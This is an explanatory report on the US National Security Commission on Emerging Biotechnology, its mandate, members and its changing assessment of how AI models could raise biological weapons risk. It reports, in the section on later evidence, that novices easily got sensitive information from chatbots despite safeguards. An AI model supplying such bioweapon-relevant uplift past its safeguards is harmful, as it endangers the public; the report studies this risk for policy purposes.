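# The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology and AI-enabled biology

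## The commission, its legal mandate and the limits it set itself

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) is a temporary advisory body of the United States Congress. Congress created it through the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2022, one of the annual laws that set military policy, and asked it to study how advances in biotechnology affect national security. The commission published its final report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, in April 2025. Its main recommendation is that the federal government spend at least $15 billion over five years so that the United States, rather than China, leads the field. The commission uses "emerging biotechnology" mainly to mean designing biological systems, devices and parts for uses ranging from cancer drugs to seeds and industrial chemicals.

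Artificial intelligence has made such design much faster. The commission cites the example of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that scientists have used to predict the three-dimensional shapes of hundreds of millions of proteins. According to the commission, work that once took months or years now takes a weekend. It calls the combination of AI and biotechnology "AIxBio".

That label covers two kinds of AI model. A large language model (LLM) is trained mainly on text, and a student who asks a chatbot why a yeast culture died is using one. A biological design tool (BDT) is trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and predicts or designs biological parts. A detergent maker might use one to find an enzyme that removes grease in cold water. The two raise different policy problems because anyone who can type a question can use a chatbot, while a design tool usually requires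 a user who understands its output. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard study of biological threats, therefore makes separate recommendations for general-purpose models and for biological tools. With both kinds, security specialists worry about "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from the model beyond what they could have got from a library, a search engine or a colleague.

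Biosafety, biosecurity and biodefense have different meanings. Biosafety means preventing accidents, as when a technician wears gloves and works in a ventilated cabinet to avoid catching the flu strain in the dish. Biosecurity means preventing theft, misuse or deliberate release, for example by locking the freezer that holds the strain. Biodefense is broader and covers preventing, detecting and responding to biological threats of any origin, including natural ones, so a city that tests its sewage for poliovirus is practicing biodefense. Gene synthesis screening is a biosecurity measure used by companies that make DNA to order. A company that screens compares each requested sequence with those of known dangers and checks who the customer is. In the United States, screening began as a voluntary industry practice, and successive administrations and Congress have since moved to regulate it (Hopkins,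 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). All these measures bear on catastrophic biological risk, the chance of an event such as an engineered pandemic that causes mass death or lasting damage to society.

### What Congress asked for

The defense act for 2022 authorized about $770 billion, and a new study commission was a tiny part of it. But Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considered the commission the act's most consequential technology provision in CNAS's *FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act* (2021).

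Section 1091 of the act, which the commission's website carries as U.S. Congress' *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2023), sets out the commission's terms. Its purpose was to examine emerging biotechnology as it bears on the present and future work of the Department of Defense. The review was broader, covering the "methods, means, and investments necessary to advance and secure" American biotechnology, biomanufacturing and "associated technologies".

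Congress then listed 12 matters for the commission to consider. The first six are about national strength: global competitiveness, keeping a technological advantage, trends in foreign investment and cooperation, funding for research, funding for development and testing, and the workforce. The seventh is risk. The other five are: ethical, legal, social and environmental questions; international standards; data sharing; ways of managing a fast-changing technology; and anything else the commission thinks relevant to national security.

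The words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in section 1091. In the closest provisions, Congress listed data science and bioinformatics among the skills the country needs, asked for ways to share data between government, industry and universities, and included "digital biosecurity" among the subjects for international standards. AI entered the commission's work as one of the "associated technologies", a phrase that Congress used repeatedly in the section but never defined. Congress had used nearly the same wording in 2018 for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, with AI and machine learning in place of biotechnology. That commission dissolved on October 1, 2021, less than three months before section 1091 became law.

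The open wording left the commission free to study AI as much as it liked, but gave it no legal duty to assess how AI models might help someone trying to cause an outbreak. The commission chose to write about that subject in white papers in 2024 and later in the final report.

Congress also said little about danger in general. The word "risk" appears in only one item of the mandate, (G), on "risks and threats associated with advances in military employment of biotechnology and biomanufacturing". Read literally, that covers a foreign army with an engineered weapon, but not a leak from a university laboratory or a terrorist who builds a virus from mail-order DNA. The commission could still take up those cases without exceeding its mandate, because several other items, above all the catch-all (L), are broad enough to include them. But if it had only worked through the list, it would have spent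 most of its time on how the United States could stay ahead.

The statute does not name China or any other rival. It refers to "global competitiveness" and to maintaining "a technological advantage". By 2025 the commission was describing its mandate in stronger terms, as a duty to recommend ways "to preserve American dominance in this field". The competition framing presents biotechnology policy chiefly as a race that the United States must win against China. It has a basis in the statute's emphasis on advantage, but the commission added the idea of a race and identified China as the opponent.

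The commission is an advisory body with no power to regulate anyone or fund a program. It can require information from any federal department, borrow staff from the Pentagon and other agencies, and get security clearances quickly. Congress required it to report to the President and the congressional defense committees, but not to the committees responsible for health or science.

### The commissioners

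Section 1091 provided for 12 members. The chair and the senior minority member of each chamber's armed services committee each chose one sitting member of Congress and one person from outside Congress. The four party leaders of the House and Senate chose one member each. The committee leaders' outside appointees had to have expertise in emerging biotechnology, in its use by policymakers and military leaders, or in national security policy. Congress reserved no seat for an expert in public health or laboratory safety.

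Filling the seats took most of 2022. The committee leaders announced their eight choices in March, and Inside Defense reported that the last four names, along with those of the chair and vice chair, became public nine months later. The Senate Armed Services Committee published the full roster in *Armed Services Committees Leadership Announces Chair and Vice Chair Selections*. Congress had allowed 45 days for appointments, after which the power to fill an empty seat lapsed and the commission shrank accordingly. Representative Ro Khanna, a commissioner, later introduced a bill that would have declared late appointments valid, which suggests there was some doubt about their legality.

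The first chair was Jason Kelly, co-founder and chief executive of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The vice chair was Michelle Rozo, a former director for technology and national security on the National Security Council. Executive Gov (2023), a news site that follows federal appointments, reported both selections. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, became chair in September 2024, and Rozo stayed on as vice chair. Kelly is no longer a member, and NSCEB's *About the Commissioners* lists 11 people.

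Four of the 11 sit in Congress, two from each party and two from each chamber: Young and Alex Padilla of California in the Senate, Stephanie Bice of Oklahoma and Khanna of California in the House. Besides Rozo, the members from outside Congress are:

- Paul Arcangeli, former staff director of the House Armed Services Committee
- Angela Belcher of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology
- Dawn Meyerriecks, former deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency for science and technology
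- Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google
- Alexander Titus, who earlier headed biotechnology in the Pentagon's research and engineering office
- Dov Zakheim, a former Pentagon comptroller

Schmidt has the longest record in AI policy. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence throughout its existence, so the two commissions share a member as well as wording. Titus has worked in areas that combine AI and biology, and in August 2026 he and Arcangeli toured AI-driven biotechnology organizations in Seattle for the commission. The commissioners' backgrounds lean toward defense, intelligence and technology, as expected given the qualifications Congress set and who chose the members.

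### How the commission made its report

The commission did its research between April 2023 and February 2025. Members and staff met more than 1,800 people from over 30 countries, visited laboratories, factories, farms and military bases, and read both classified and public material. All the commissioners then reviewed and approved the text.

Unanimous agreement among Republicans, Democrats, a technology executive and former defense officials makes a recommendation easier to turn into a bill. It is weaker as evidence that the recommendations are right, because people who must all sign a document have reason to leave out points they disagree on. Similarly, the number of interviews indicates how widely the commission consulted, but not how much weight it gave any group's answers.

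The commission also issued a classified annex with further detail on how policymakers should prioritize biotechnology for national security. People with the right clearance and a validated need to know can request it. Outside critics cannot see any intelligence the annex may contain about foreign weapons programs, so they have to judge the commission's account of danger on the public text alone.

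That text has six parts, which the commission calls pillars: giving biotechnology priority in the federal government, helping companies grow, using biotechnology for defense, out-innovating rivals, training a workforce, and working with allies. The Congressional Research Service, whose nonpartisan staff brief members of Congress, counted 49 recommendations across the six in its *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025). In a little over a third of them, the commission signaled priority by writing that Congress "must" act, for instance by creating a biotechnology office at the White House; elsewhere it used "should". The fourth pillar, on innovation, contains most of what concerns AI directly, as well as the recommendation on safety and security. In it, the commission calls for AI-ready biological data, recorded to common standards so that developers can combine it and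 train models on it.

### What the commission left out

The commission attached a statement of scope to its final report that explains much about how the report treats danger. The statement defines national security to include economic resilience and competitiveness, health, food, and energy as well as military matters. Under this definition, a drug shortage caused by a trade dispute is a security problem. The report opens with an imagined crisis of this kind, in which Beijing withholds a cancer cure during a confrontation over Taiwan.

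The commission limited its biodefense recommendations to cases where emerging biotechnology is the source of the problem or part of the solution. It explained that biological threats "exist without biotechnology" and remain deadly. For the full range of these threats, it referred readers to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, whose work it did not want to duplicate, and to the Defense Department's first Biodefense Posture Review.

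The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense has a similar name to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology but quite different standing. It is a private group of former senior officials, supported by donors and housed at the Atlantic Council, a think tank. Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, and Donna Shalala, a former health secretary, lead it. Its members know the field and have influence, but section 1091 does not apply to it, so it has no statutory right to information from agencies and no sitting members of Congress among its commissioners to introduce the bills.

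The report's scope excludes a natural influenza pandemic and an attack with anthrax grown by old methods, but includes a virus that someone designed with an AI model. The division of labor does not justify saying little about AI-enabled threats, which belong to emerging biotechnology on any reading, but it does explain why the report says little about what happens after an outbreak begins. Hospitals, disease surveillance and stockpiles of protective equipment work much the same way whether a pathogen came from an animal or a laboratory. They are the core of biodefense and would strongly affect whether an engineered outbreak became a catastrophe. The commission's contribution to this part of biodefense is mostly indirect. It argued that its proposed data system, pilot-scale factories and research programs would help American researchers produce medicines against biological threats.

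Section 1091 did not require this boundary. Item (L) would have allowed a much fuller treatment of biodefense, but the commission chose not to provide one, sensibly, to avoid duplication. It has treated other limits as flexible. In the final report, it set aside brain-computer interfaces, which link the nervous system to a machine, as a far-future application outside its primary focus. In September 2026, it published an analysis of them that presents China as the emerging leader.

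### Deadlines and the end date

Section 1091 took effect in January 2022 and originally required the commission to give Congress an interim report a year later and a final report in January 2024. The commission missed both dates, releasing the interim report in December 2023 and the final report on April 8, 2025, but Congress had meanwhile relaxed the schedule. The *BioTech Innovation and National Security Continuation Act* (2024), which Khanna introduced in October 2024, presupposed that the commission already had three years for its final report and would have added six months.

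The end date has also moved, and the commission's own publications give different dates. Under section 1091 as enacted, the commission terminates 18 months after it submits the final report. The report repeats this rule, which would have closed the commission in early October 2026. But in its September newsletter, NSCEB (2026) wrote that its "statutory authority from Congress expires on December 31, 2026", and it published the next issue as usual on October 13. Khanna's bill had proposed the December date, so Congress appears to have written the change into law, through that bill or other legislation. In early December 2026 the commission therefore still exists, with less than four weeks left.

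Congress gave the commission no particular task for the months after the report, and the commission chose to work on getting its recommendations enacted. Commissioners and staff have worked with congressional offices on bills, endorsed some of them and toured 27 states to build support. The commission is therefore an advocate for the program it wrote, and its published tallies of legislative success come from an interested party. Since the autumn it has been asking companies, universities and other supporters to each choose one new action to continue the work in 2027.

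## How the commission judged the biological risks of AI in 2023 and 2024

### The interim report

The commission gave its first full public account of biotechnology's risks in its interim report of December 2023. The report arranged early findings and a research plan for the following year under three aims, which outside experts came to call pillars. The first was to prepare the federal government for "the age of biology" by simplifying product regulation, hiring people who understand the science and working with allies. The second was to speed up innovation through research funding, data, factories and training. The third was to protect against misuse and promote norms for responsible use.

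The third pillar of the plan in NSCEB's *Interim Report* (2023) takes up three of the plan's 19 pages and covers more than the military risks that Congress had listed. The commissioners added hostile non-state groups, harm to vulnerable people, and accidents, which they expected to "inevitably occur". They noted that nobody had codified best practices for screening DNA orders and promised to look at ways to codify them. They also planned to examine how existing safety proposals might fail, for example because agencies lacked resources or did not coordinate.

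In late 2023 the commission still saw AI mainly as a way to do research faster, and had not yet taken a view on how dangerous it was. In the pages on misuse, it did not mention AI by name and wrote only of biology converging with "other emerging technologies". It discussed AI under innovation instead, noting that other parts of government had already explored the technology's promises and risks in depth and that the commission's own interest was in helping experts adopt it. It did list safeguards among the things to explore, because "advanced computing systems could be misused".

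### The staff white papers

The commission's staff first offered a view a month later, in January 2024, when they published four two-page papers on AIxBio for policymakers new to the subject. Commissioners with relevant expertise gave input, but the commission did not adopt the papers as its own. The first three carry a notice that their contents "do not necessarily represent positions officially adopted by the Commission". The notice on the fourth is a little stronger and describes its policy options as ideas the commission was considering. The papers are therefore good evidence of how the commission's specialists reasoned, but weaker evidence of what its four members of Congress believed.

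White Paper 1, *Introduction to AI and Biotech* (2024), by NSCEB staff, explains the difference between large language models and biological design tools and names three key risks. The first is that the United States fails to take advantage of AI in biotechnology and cedes ground to competitors. The second is that models give inaccurate answers, leading researchers to waste time and money on experiments that won't work. The third is that AI helps someone create a harmful biological agent. The paper does not say that the risks are ranked. On biological weapons, it says there was "very little quantitative study" of what anyone could do with AI's help.

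White Paper 2 gives 11 examples of beneficial uses of AI in biology, including drug discovery, bread with a longer shelf life, self-driving tractors and biofuel refineries. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the federal government on science, reprinted it in their *Workshop Background Reading* (2024). The example on pandemics describes a tool that researchers at Harvard Medical School and the University of Oxford had built to predict future variants of concern in viruses such as the one that causes COVID-19, and a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory program for developing antibodies quickly. A model that predicts how a virus will change might also interest someone who wants a more dangerous virus, but staff left that kind of problem to the next paper.

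### How White Paper 3 sorted the risks

White Paper 3, *Risks of AIxBio* (2024), by NSCEB staff, proposed that policymakers judge risk by three factors: the type of AI tool, the user's skill in biological experiments, and whether the user means well or ill. It combined the first two factors into four cases, adapting a table from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, and assigned risks to each case.

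| User | Large language model | Biological design tool |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | May wrongly believe that they know enough to make a weapon | None of concern, because an amateur probably cannot use the tool |
| Expert | None of concern | Could design more harmful pathogens, or ones that evade screening or detection; small chance of doing harm by accident |

An amateur can use a chatbot to collect and summarize published research, including material about pathogens. Staff accepted that this could help someone with bad intentions, but they thought the help was small. The only risk they listed in the table was false confidence.

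An expert can use a chatbot to get tips on why an experiment failed and to try out ideas. Staff saw no current risk of concern here, presumably because an expert already knows most of what the model could offer. But they also listed among the "advantages" of this case that an LLM could help an expert think up new harmful agents, which is a risk if the expert is malicious. Staff may have judged the help too slight to matter, but they did not explain, and this is the least convincing cell of the table.

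The third case, an amateur with a design tool, seemed safe because using the tool took a substantial understanding of both biology and computer science. Staff placed the serious risk in the fourth case, an expert with a design tool, because an expert has that understanding. A trained scientist with bad intentions could use the tool to reach a working result with fewer experiments, or to produce DNA designs that screening software would miss.

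For AI to add much danger, the model has to supply something a person could not easily find elsewhere, and the user has to be able to turn it into a physical organism. The staff thought that LLMs only repeated published text and that amateurs lacked the necessary laboratory skill, so only an expert using a design tool met both conditions.

Commission staff concluded that LLMs "do not significantly increase the risk of the creation of a bioweapon". They reasoned that an LLM offered no information beyond what was already on the internet, so even a worrying fact about a virus would come from a paper that anyone could read. They also noted that altering a virus takes long hands-on training, which an LLM cannot give. The staff limited this conclusion to the models of the time and urged developers to think about guardrails before LLMs improved.

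The first reason was open to doubt even then. People may be unable to use public information if they do not know which papers to read, cannot understand them or cannot tell the good ones from the bad. Staff themselves noted that LLMs could quickly gather and combine information and explain complex technical language. Those abilities may help an amateur a good deal.

Intent, the third factor, plays a small part in the analysis. Staff conceded that it is difficult to determine, and the table omits it. They used it mainly to discuss accidents, such as when a model trained on incomplete or biased data leads a well-meaning researcher to make something more harmful than intended. Staff wanted future safeguards to account for such accidents as well as deliberate misuse.

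### What the staff knew and did not know

White Paper 3 has ten source notes. For the claim that LLMs added nothing to what was already available on the internet, NSCEB staff cited an article in the magazine *Foreign Policy* and a report by the research institute RAND. Elsewhere they relied on the Georgetown explainer, a company's press release and two written statements to the Senate, one of them by Titus, a commissioner. They did no experiments. That is normal for a two-page briefing, but their judgement about LLMs rested on very little evidence.

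Commission staff wrote that few empirical studies measured the actual risk that a particular large language model or biological design tool would lead to a harmful agent, and that most of what people knew came from demonstrations by researchers. For instance, scientists had used design tools to generate potentially risky genetic sequences on a computer, but nobody had shown whether those sequences would do anything harmful if someone made them. Staff suggested that government or industry set up safe, systematic ways to find out.

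Staff also saw a weakness in their table, which treats the two kinds of tool as separate. If a future chatbot could operate a design tool for its user, the tool's difficulty would no longer keep amateurs out. They called this "still far from a reality", but in the same passage they reported that the drug company Recursion had just announced a chatbot that controlled a suite of design tools. Only Recursion's employees could use it.

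### The 11 policy options

White Paper 4, NSCEB's *Policy Options for AIxBio*, contains 11 ideas for Congress and the executive branch. Seven of them would promote innovation:

- a central office to collect and standardize biological data from federal agencies
- a high-performance computing cluster for AIxBio
- a pilot program giving researchers a safe computing environment, models and data for AI in biology
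- a national network of cloud labs, which are automated laboratories that scientists operate remotely
- a consortium of government, industry and universities to share best practices and data
- an international working group, perhaps within the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand
- a Pentagon partnership with industry to try out near-term military uses

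Two more options concern oversight. Agencies, AI developers and scientific journals could agree on guidance for publishing the code of potentially harmful models, and on guardrails for models open to the public. Congress could also have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up an independent group to assess the risks of individual models. Staff wanted the group to work quickly so that it would not "stifle innovation".

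The last two are about future risk. Intelligence agencies could report every year on emerging AIxBio threats and possible countermeasures, in an unclassified document with a classified annex if necessary. They would work with academic and industry experts and would have to hire more people trained in both AI and biology. Staff expected the assessments to justify new forms of oversight. This was a sensible response to the gaps in White Paper 3, because its judgement held only "at this time" and needed regular checking.

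The final option was to compare American biotechnology with that of strategic adversaries. Staff argued that the government needed the comparison to "appropriately calibrate AIxBio oversight policies" and avoid giving up any competitive advantage. The strictness of safety rules would then depend partly on how the United States was doing against its rivals, an idea that drew an objection within weeks.

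### What outside experts asked for

Four organizations with long experience in biosecurity raised the objection in April 2024: the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Federation of American Scientists, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biological program, and the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M University. Their joint paper, *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* (Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues, 2024), praises the commission for making protection against misuse one of its three pillars. It also supports many of the staff's options, including the consortium, the independent assessment group and the annual intelligence reports.

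The four organizations wanted the commission to decide which dangers mattered most, and they proposed two priorities, both about pandemics. One was AI that makes it easier to bring back viruses that are extinct or survive only in laboratories and repositories. The other was AI that makes it easier to create new or enhanced agents capable of starting a pandemic. White Paper 3 had sorted risks by tool and user and paid little attention to the size of the harm, so a poison that could kill a few people and a virus that could kill millions might fall into the same category. Hopkins and colleagues argued that guarding against the narrow class of pandemic risks would let the vast majority of AI work in biology go ahead unobstructed.

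The four organizations asked for two main requirements. Developers of highly capable models would have to test them for pandemic-level risks before release, including by "red teaming", in which testers deliberately try to get harmful results. Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen every customer and every order, and buyers would have to use companies that screen. The commission was already considering DNA screening, but screening catches a dangerous design only when someone tries to turn it into physical material, so the organizations also wanted earlier safeguards. They added that it was unclear whether any federal agency had the authority to audit AI models or to act if a model proved dangerous.

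They agreed that the government should know where the country stood against its competitors. But they wrote that oversight policies "should not be primarily calibrated as a result of competitive analyses", and that the principal aim should be to protect the public from the gravest risks.

The four organizations also found hazards in options that staff had presented as aids to innovation. Cloud labs reduce the skill needed to run an experiment, so the organizations wanted rules on checking samples, users and experiments in place before the government built a network of these labs. They asked for controlled access to the kinds of biological data that could help a model predict the traits that make a pathogen dangerous. They thought publication guidance would come too late, because scientists share information with collaborators before submitting a paper. They also considered the Five Eyes alliance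 too small a forum for a problem that could arise in any country.

This criticism was fair, because staff had largely separated ways to promote AI in biology from ways to control its dangers, when a cloud lab or a dataset can belong on both lists. The request for mandatory testing has since gained support among researchers and in industry. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* similarly argues that models trained on biological data should be tested before release, with priority for risks that could lead to pandemics. According to the Congressional Research Service, the AI company Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that governments require leading developers to test for catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency.

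### Two National Academies studies

The commission also asked the National Academies to study how AI and automated laboratories could serve biotechnology, and sponsored a workshop on the subject on April 3 and 4, 2024. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Laboratories for Biotechnology* (2024) records that Joe Buccina of the commission's staff repeated the three risks from White Paper 1 at the workshop in a slightly different form. He added a fourth, that automated laboratories would be more exposed to cyberattack.

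The National Academies published the full study, *Strategic Report on Research and Development in Biotechnology for Defense Innovation* (2025), before the commission's final report. The study's main proposal is a research network called BioCATALYST, led by the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence, which would link AI models, automated experiments and data for national security purposes. The other three recommendations are that the network maintain AI-ready datasets, with access ranging from public to classified depending on sensitivity; run pilot projects to test military usefulness; and find partners early to turn research into products. The Academies estimate that the network would need eight to ten years to mature fully, according to AFCEA's *Biotechnology Commission Recommends Rapid Research and Development Investment*.

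The study does not settle how dangerous AI is. It concentrates on bio-based materials and leaves out health, agriculture and traditional biodefense. It discusses misuse, says the network should set standards for managing risk, and stresses that the United States must be seen to comply with the treaty banning biological weapons. But none of its four recommendations is mainly meant to prevent misuse. The study did answer the commission's main question, which was how to exploit AI in biology for defense.

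A separate National Academies study, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), examined the risks. The Defense Department, not the commission, requested it under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. According to the National Academies, Titus was a member of the committee that wrote it, and Meyerriecks, another commissioner, was one of the reviewers. *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025) announced the study's release in March 2025.

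The committee examined three harmful uses of design tools. It found that the tools could already design simple biological molecules such as toxins, including some that might get past DNA screening, but that the harm would probably stay local. When used to make existing pathogens more virulent, the tools might model very specific features, but they lacked the data to handle the full complexity of the problem. No available tool could design a virus from scratch. In every case, someone would still have to physically produce the agent, and AI did not necessarily make that easier.

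These findings support White Paper 3's most important point, that design tools could help a capable person get around safeguards. They also distinguish between local harm and a pandemic, which the white paper did not. The serious risk of early 2025 was still some way short of a pandemic, the worst case.

The committee expected its findings to become outdated, and the finding that no tool could design a virus soon did. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of these viruses worked in the laboratory. This was still far from designing a human pandemic, since the researchers started from a well-known and very simple virus and the results were no threat to people.

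To keep up with such changes, the National Academies recommended an "if-then" strategy. If a certain kind of dataset appears, officials should check whether models trained on it have gained a worrying ability and, if so, assess the risk and act. The National Academies committee regarded data as the best early sign of what models would be able to do. The commission's later plan to supply AI developers with much more biological data would therefore need this kind of monitoring.

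### Later evidence on chatbots and novices

Two studies published in February 2026 put White Paper 3's verdict on LLMs to a harder test. They examined both of the staff's reasons for it, that chatbots offer nothing beyond what is already on the internet and that they cannot teach laboratory skill. One study was done on computers and the other in a laboratory.

In the first, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments tried to solve a range of difficult problems on a computer. Some could use several leading LLMs, while others had only the internet. Those with LLMs were about four times as accurate. Four of the eight sets of tasks allowed a comparison with experts, and on three of those, novices with LLMs did better than experts who had only the internet. Nearly 90% of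 participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

The study has weaknesses. Ten people did most of the written work, everyone knew which group they were in, and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have made the novices look better by comparison. But a fourfold difference is too large for these flaws alone to explain. The control group had the internet, which the commission's staff had used as their yardstick, and did much worse. By 2025, the claim that LLMs offered nothing useful beyond the internet was wrong. They helped by finding, explaining and applying knowledge, whether or not it was new.

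The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. Zhang and colleagues concluded that people were not making full use of the models' abilities. They also cite the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical questions about laboratory problems. The leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on this test, even in the experts' own specialties.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the second of the staff's reasons in a laboratory. They noted that earlier public studies with human participants, including RAND's, had mostly tested planning and finding information in text. They randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience, to work with either the internet alone or the internet and LLMs. The LLMs came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,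 and the companies' safety filters were off.

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five tasks that together model how a scientist produces a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone, without protocols, and were trained only in safety and in using LLMs. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks. In the LLM group 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), and in the internet group 5 of 76 (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant.

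The smaller results, however, tended to favor the LLM group. In cell culture, which involves keeping living cells growing, 69% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The LLM group also got further through the procedures at 21 of 22 monitored steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLM access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

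The trial therefore supports a modest version of the staff's claim, that a chatbot in mid-2025 could not replace hands-on training, at least for a lone beginner with eight weeks. Models often gave wrong answers on a task that required them to analyze genetic sequences, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. But only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It also did not test teams, longer efforts or the much stronger models of late 2026.

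It casts some doubt on the one risk that staff did assign to amateurs with LLMs, false confidence. The LLM users' belief that the models were helping them fell between the second and eighth weeks. Failing in the laboratory seems to have corrected any overconfidence they began with, but people who never get as far as laboratory work would not have their overconfidence corrected this way.

AI companies have become more cautious than the white paper. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's own trials found that AI help notably improved novices' plans for acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to the company's decision in 2025 to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that newer model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers help with known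 kinds of weapons rather than novel ones. This was a precautionary judgement by the model's developer and does not prove that a novice could succeed, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that LLMs add no significant risk. The staff's conclusion was defensible for the models of January 2024, but it is not a reliable description of current ones.

The line between LLMs and design tools has also blurred. *From capability uplift to capability governance* describes a shift from isolated design tools to integrated systems, in which risk depends on how models, data, automated laboratories and DNA suppliers connect. The staff had foreseen this shift and misjudged only how soon it would come. If an LLM can run a design tool on request, the table's assurance about amateurs no longer holds, although laboratory work remains difficult.

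Researchers have paid much less attention to experts who use LLMs. Hong and colleagues studied only novices, and Zhang and colleagues used experts only as a comparison group without LLMs. Yet experts already have the laboratory skill that the novices were held back by lacking, and a model that outperforms most virologists at solving practical problems could plausibly save them time. Of the two cases in which staff saw no risk of concern, this one most needs a new assessment.

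## The plan to supply AI models with biological data

Developers trained the first chatbots largely on text already on the internet, but biology has no equivalent store of data. Laboratories record results in different formats, even within one university, and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology found that a researcher might need months to answer a single question from existing data. One of the world's most comprehensive collections of genetic data, at the National Center for Biotechnology Information, consists of separate databases that nobody designed for use together. In its final report, the commission therefore treated data as the main limit on AI in biology and asked Congress to pay for a national system to produce and share data.

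### The AlphaFold example

The commission's main evidence is AlphaFold. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and most medicines work by fitting that shape. For more than 50 years, biologists could not reliably predict the shape from the chain. A single protein could in principle fold in about 10^300 ways, far too many to check one by one. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on proteins whose shapes scientists had already worked out, and it can now predict most structures to within the width of an atom. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins by computer.

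The known shapes came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists have filled over decades, mostly one structure at a time. Contributors must describe their data in a standard way and meet quality requirements, so a computer can compare entries. According to *Updated resources for exploring experimentally-determined PDB structures and Computed Structure Models*, the archive's American website offers more than 227,000 structures determined by experiment. The commission argued that AlphaFold would have been impossible without this work and wanted the same done for the rest of biology.

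AlphaFold is good evidence that AI needs well-kept data, but weaker evidence that data is enough. Rival teams could use the same archive, so the design of DeepMind's model mattered too. Protein structure data is also unusually uniform, with every entry giving the same kind of information in much the same form. An organism's traits, by contrast, depend on its genes, how they interact and its surroundings, and no archive records all of that in one agreed format. Still, a lack of data does seem to be holding back other fields. When Harwell Campus, a British science park, announced an open dataset and model called OpenBind, it said that a lack of data was the reason AI had affected drug discovery less than protein structure prediction.

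### From national parks to trained models

The commission's proposed system runs from collecting samples to training models. Five recommendations cover most of it.

| Step | Recommendation | Lead agency | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect genomes on public lands | 4.1c | Department of the Interior | $355 million |
| Run experiments in cloud labs | 4.1d | National Science Foundation | $80 million |
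| Set standards for AI-ready data | 4.1b | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | $890 million |
| Give researchers access | 4.1a | Department of Energy | $700 million |
| Fund research, including new models | 4.3b | Executive Office of the President | $5 billion |

The total is about $7 billion, nearly half of the $15.1 billion the commission requested for all its recommendations. Most of this is for the research program, only part of which concerns AI. The commission marked its priorities with the word "must," and of the five, it used that word only for the access system.

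Under the commission's plan, the Interior Department would sequence the genomes of animals, plants, fungi and bacteria, starting in five national parks. Parks would compete for selection by submitting species inventories, research questions and plans for sampling and public education. The program would then expand to twenty more parks and later to other federal land. The commission hoped that organisms from extreme places, such as Yellowstone's hot springs, would have useful chemistry, just as penicillin, which a fungus made for its own survival, became an antibiotic. It also noted that American natural history collections already hold 800 million to 1 billion specimens, most of which researchers have not used. None of its data recommendations provides for sequencing these specimens, though starting with them might be cheaper, at least where their DNA has survived.

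**Cloud labs.** A genome sequence lists an organism's genetic letters, but scientists need experiments to learn what many of them do. The commission wanted robots to do more of these experiments. The National Science Foundation would survey the existing cloud labs, most of which researchers find too expensive, and then fund at least two new ones, then at least three more. The budget allows at most $16 million for each new lab, and less if any of the money goes to existing labs.

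The commission distinguished cloud labs, which a scientist programs remotely, from autonomous laboratories, where AI plans and repeats the experiments. The distinction may not last, since an AI agent can send instructions to a cloud lab over the internet just as a person can. In 2024 four biosecurity organizations asked the commission for rules on checking users, samples and experiments before the government built a network of such laboratories. The recommendation does not include these rules, although the foundation could add them in its planning phase.

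**Standards.** NIST would spend two years defining AI-ready biological data and testing the definition with researchers, then three years putting it into practice. The commission set six minimum requirements. The data must:

- be compatible with the Web of Biological Data, the access system described below
- be accessible within one year of collection through an application programming interface, which lets one computer program request data from another
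- carry machine-readable descriptions, so that other researchers can reuse it
- be in a form that researchers can adjust to a common scale and combine with other datasets
- include all controls and outputs, which apparently means the comparison measurements in an experiment as well as its results
- be available raw, before any processing

Federal funding rules would then require recipients to produce large datasets in this form, with case-by-case exemptions. None of the six requirements in the definition concerns misuse, although NIST's wider program would include biosafety and biosecurity standards. The program's cost is unclear because the commission requests $640 million in an appendix but lists $890 million in the funding table.

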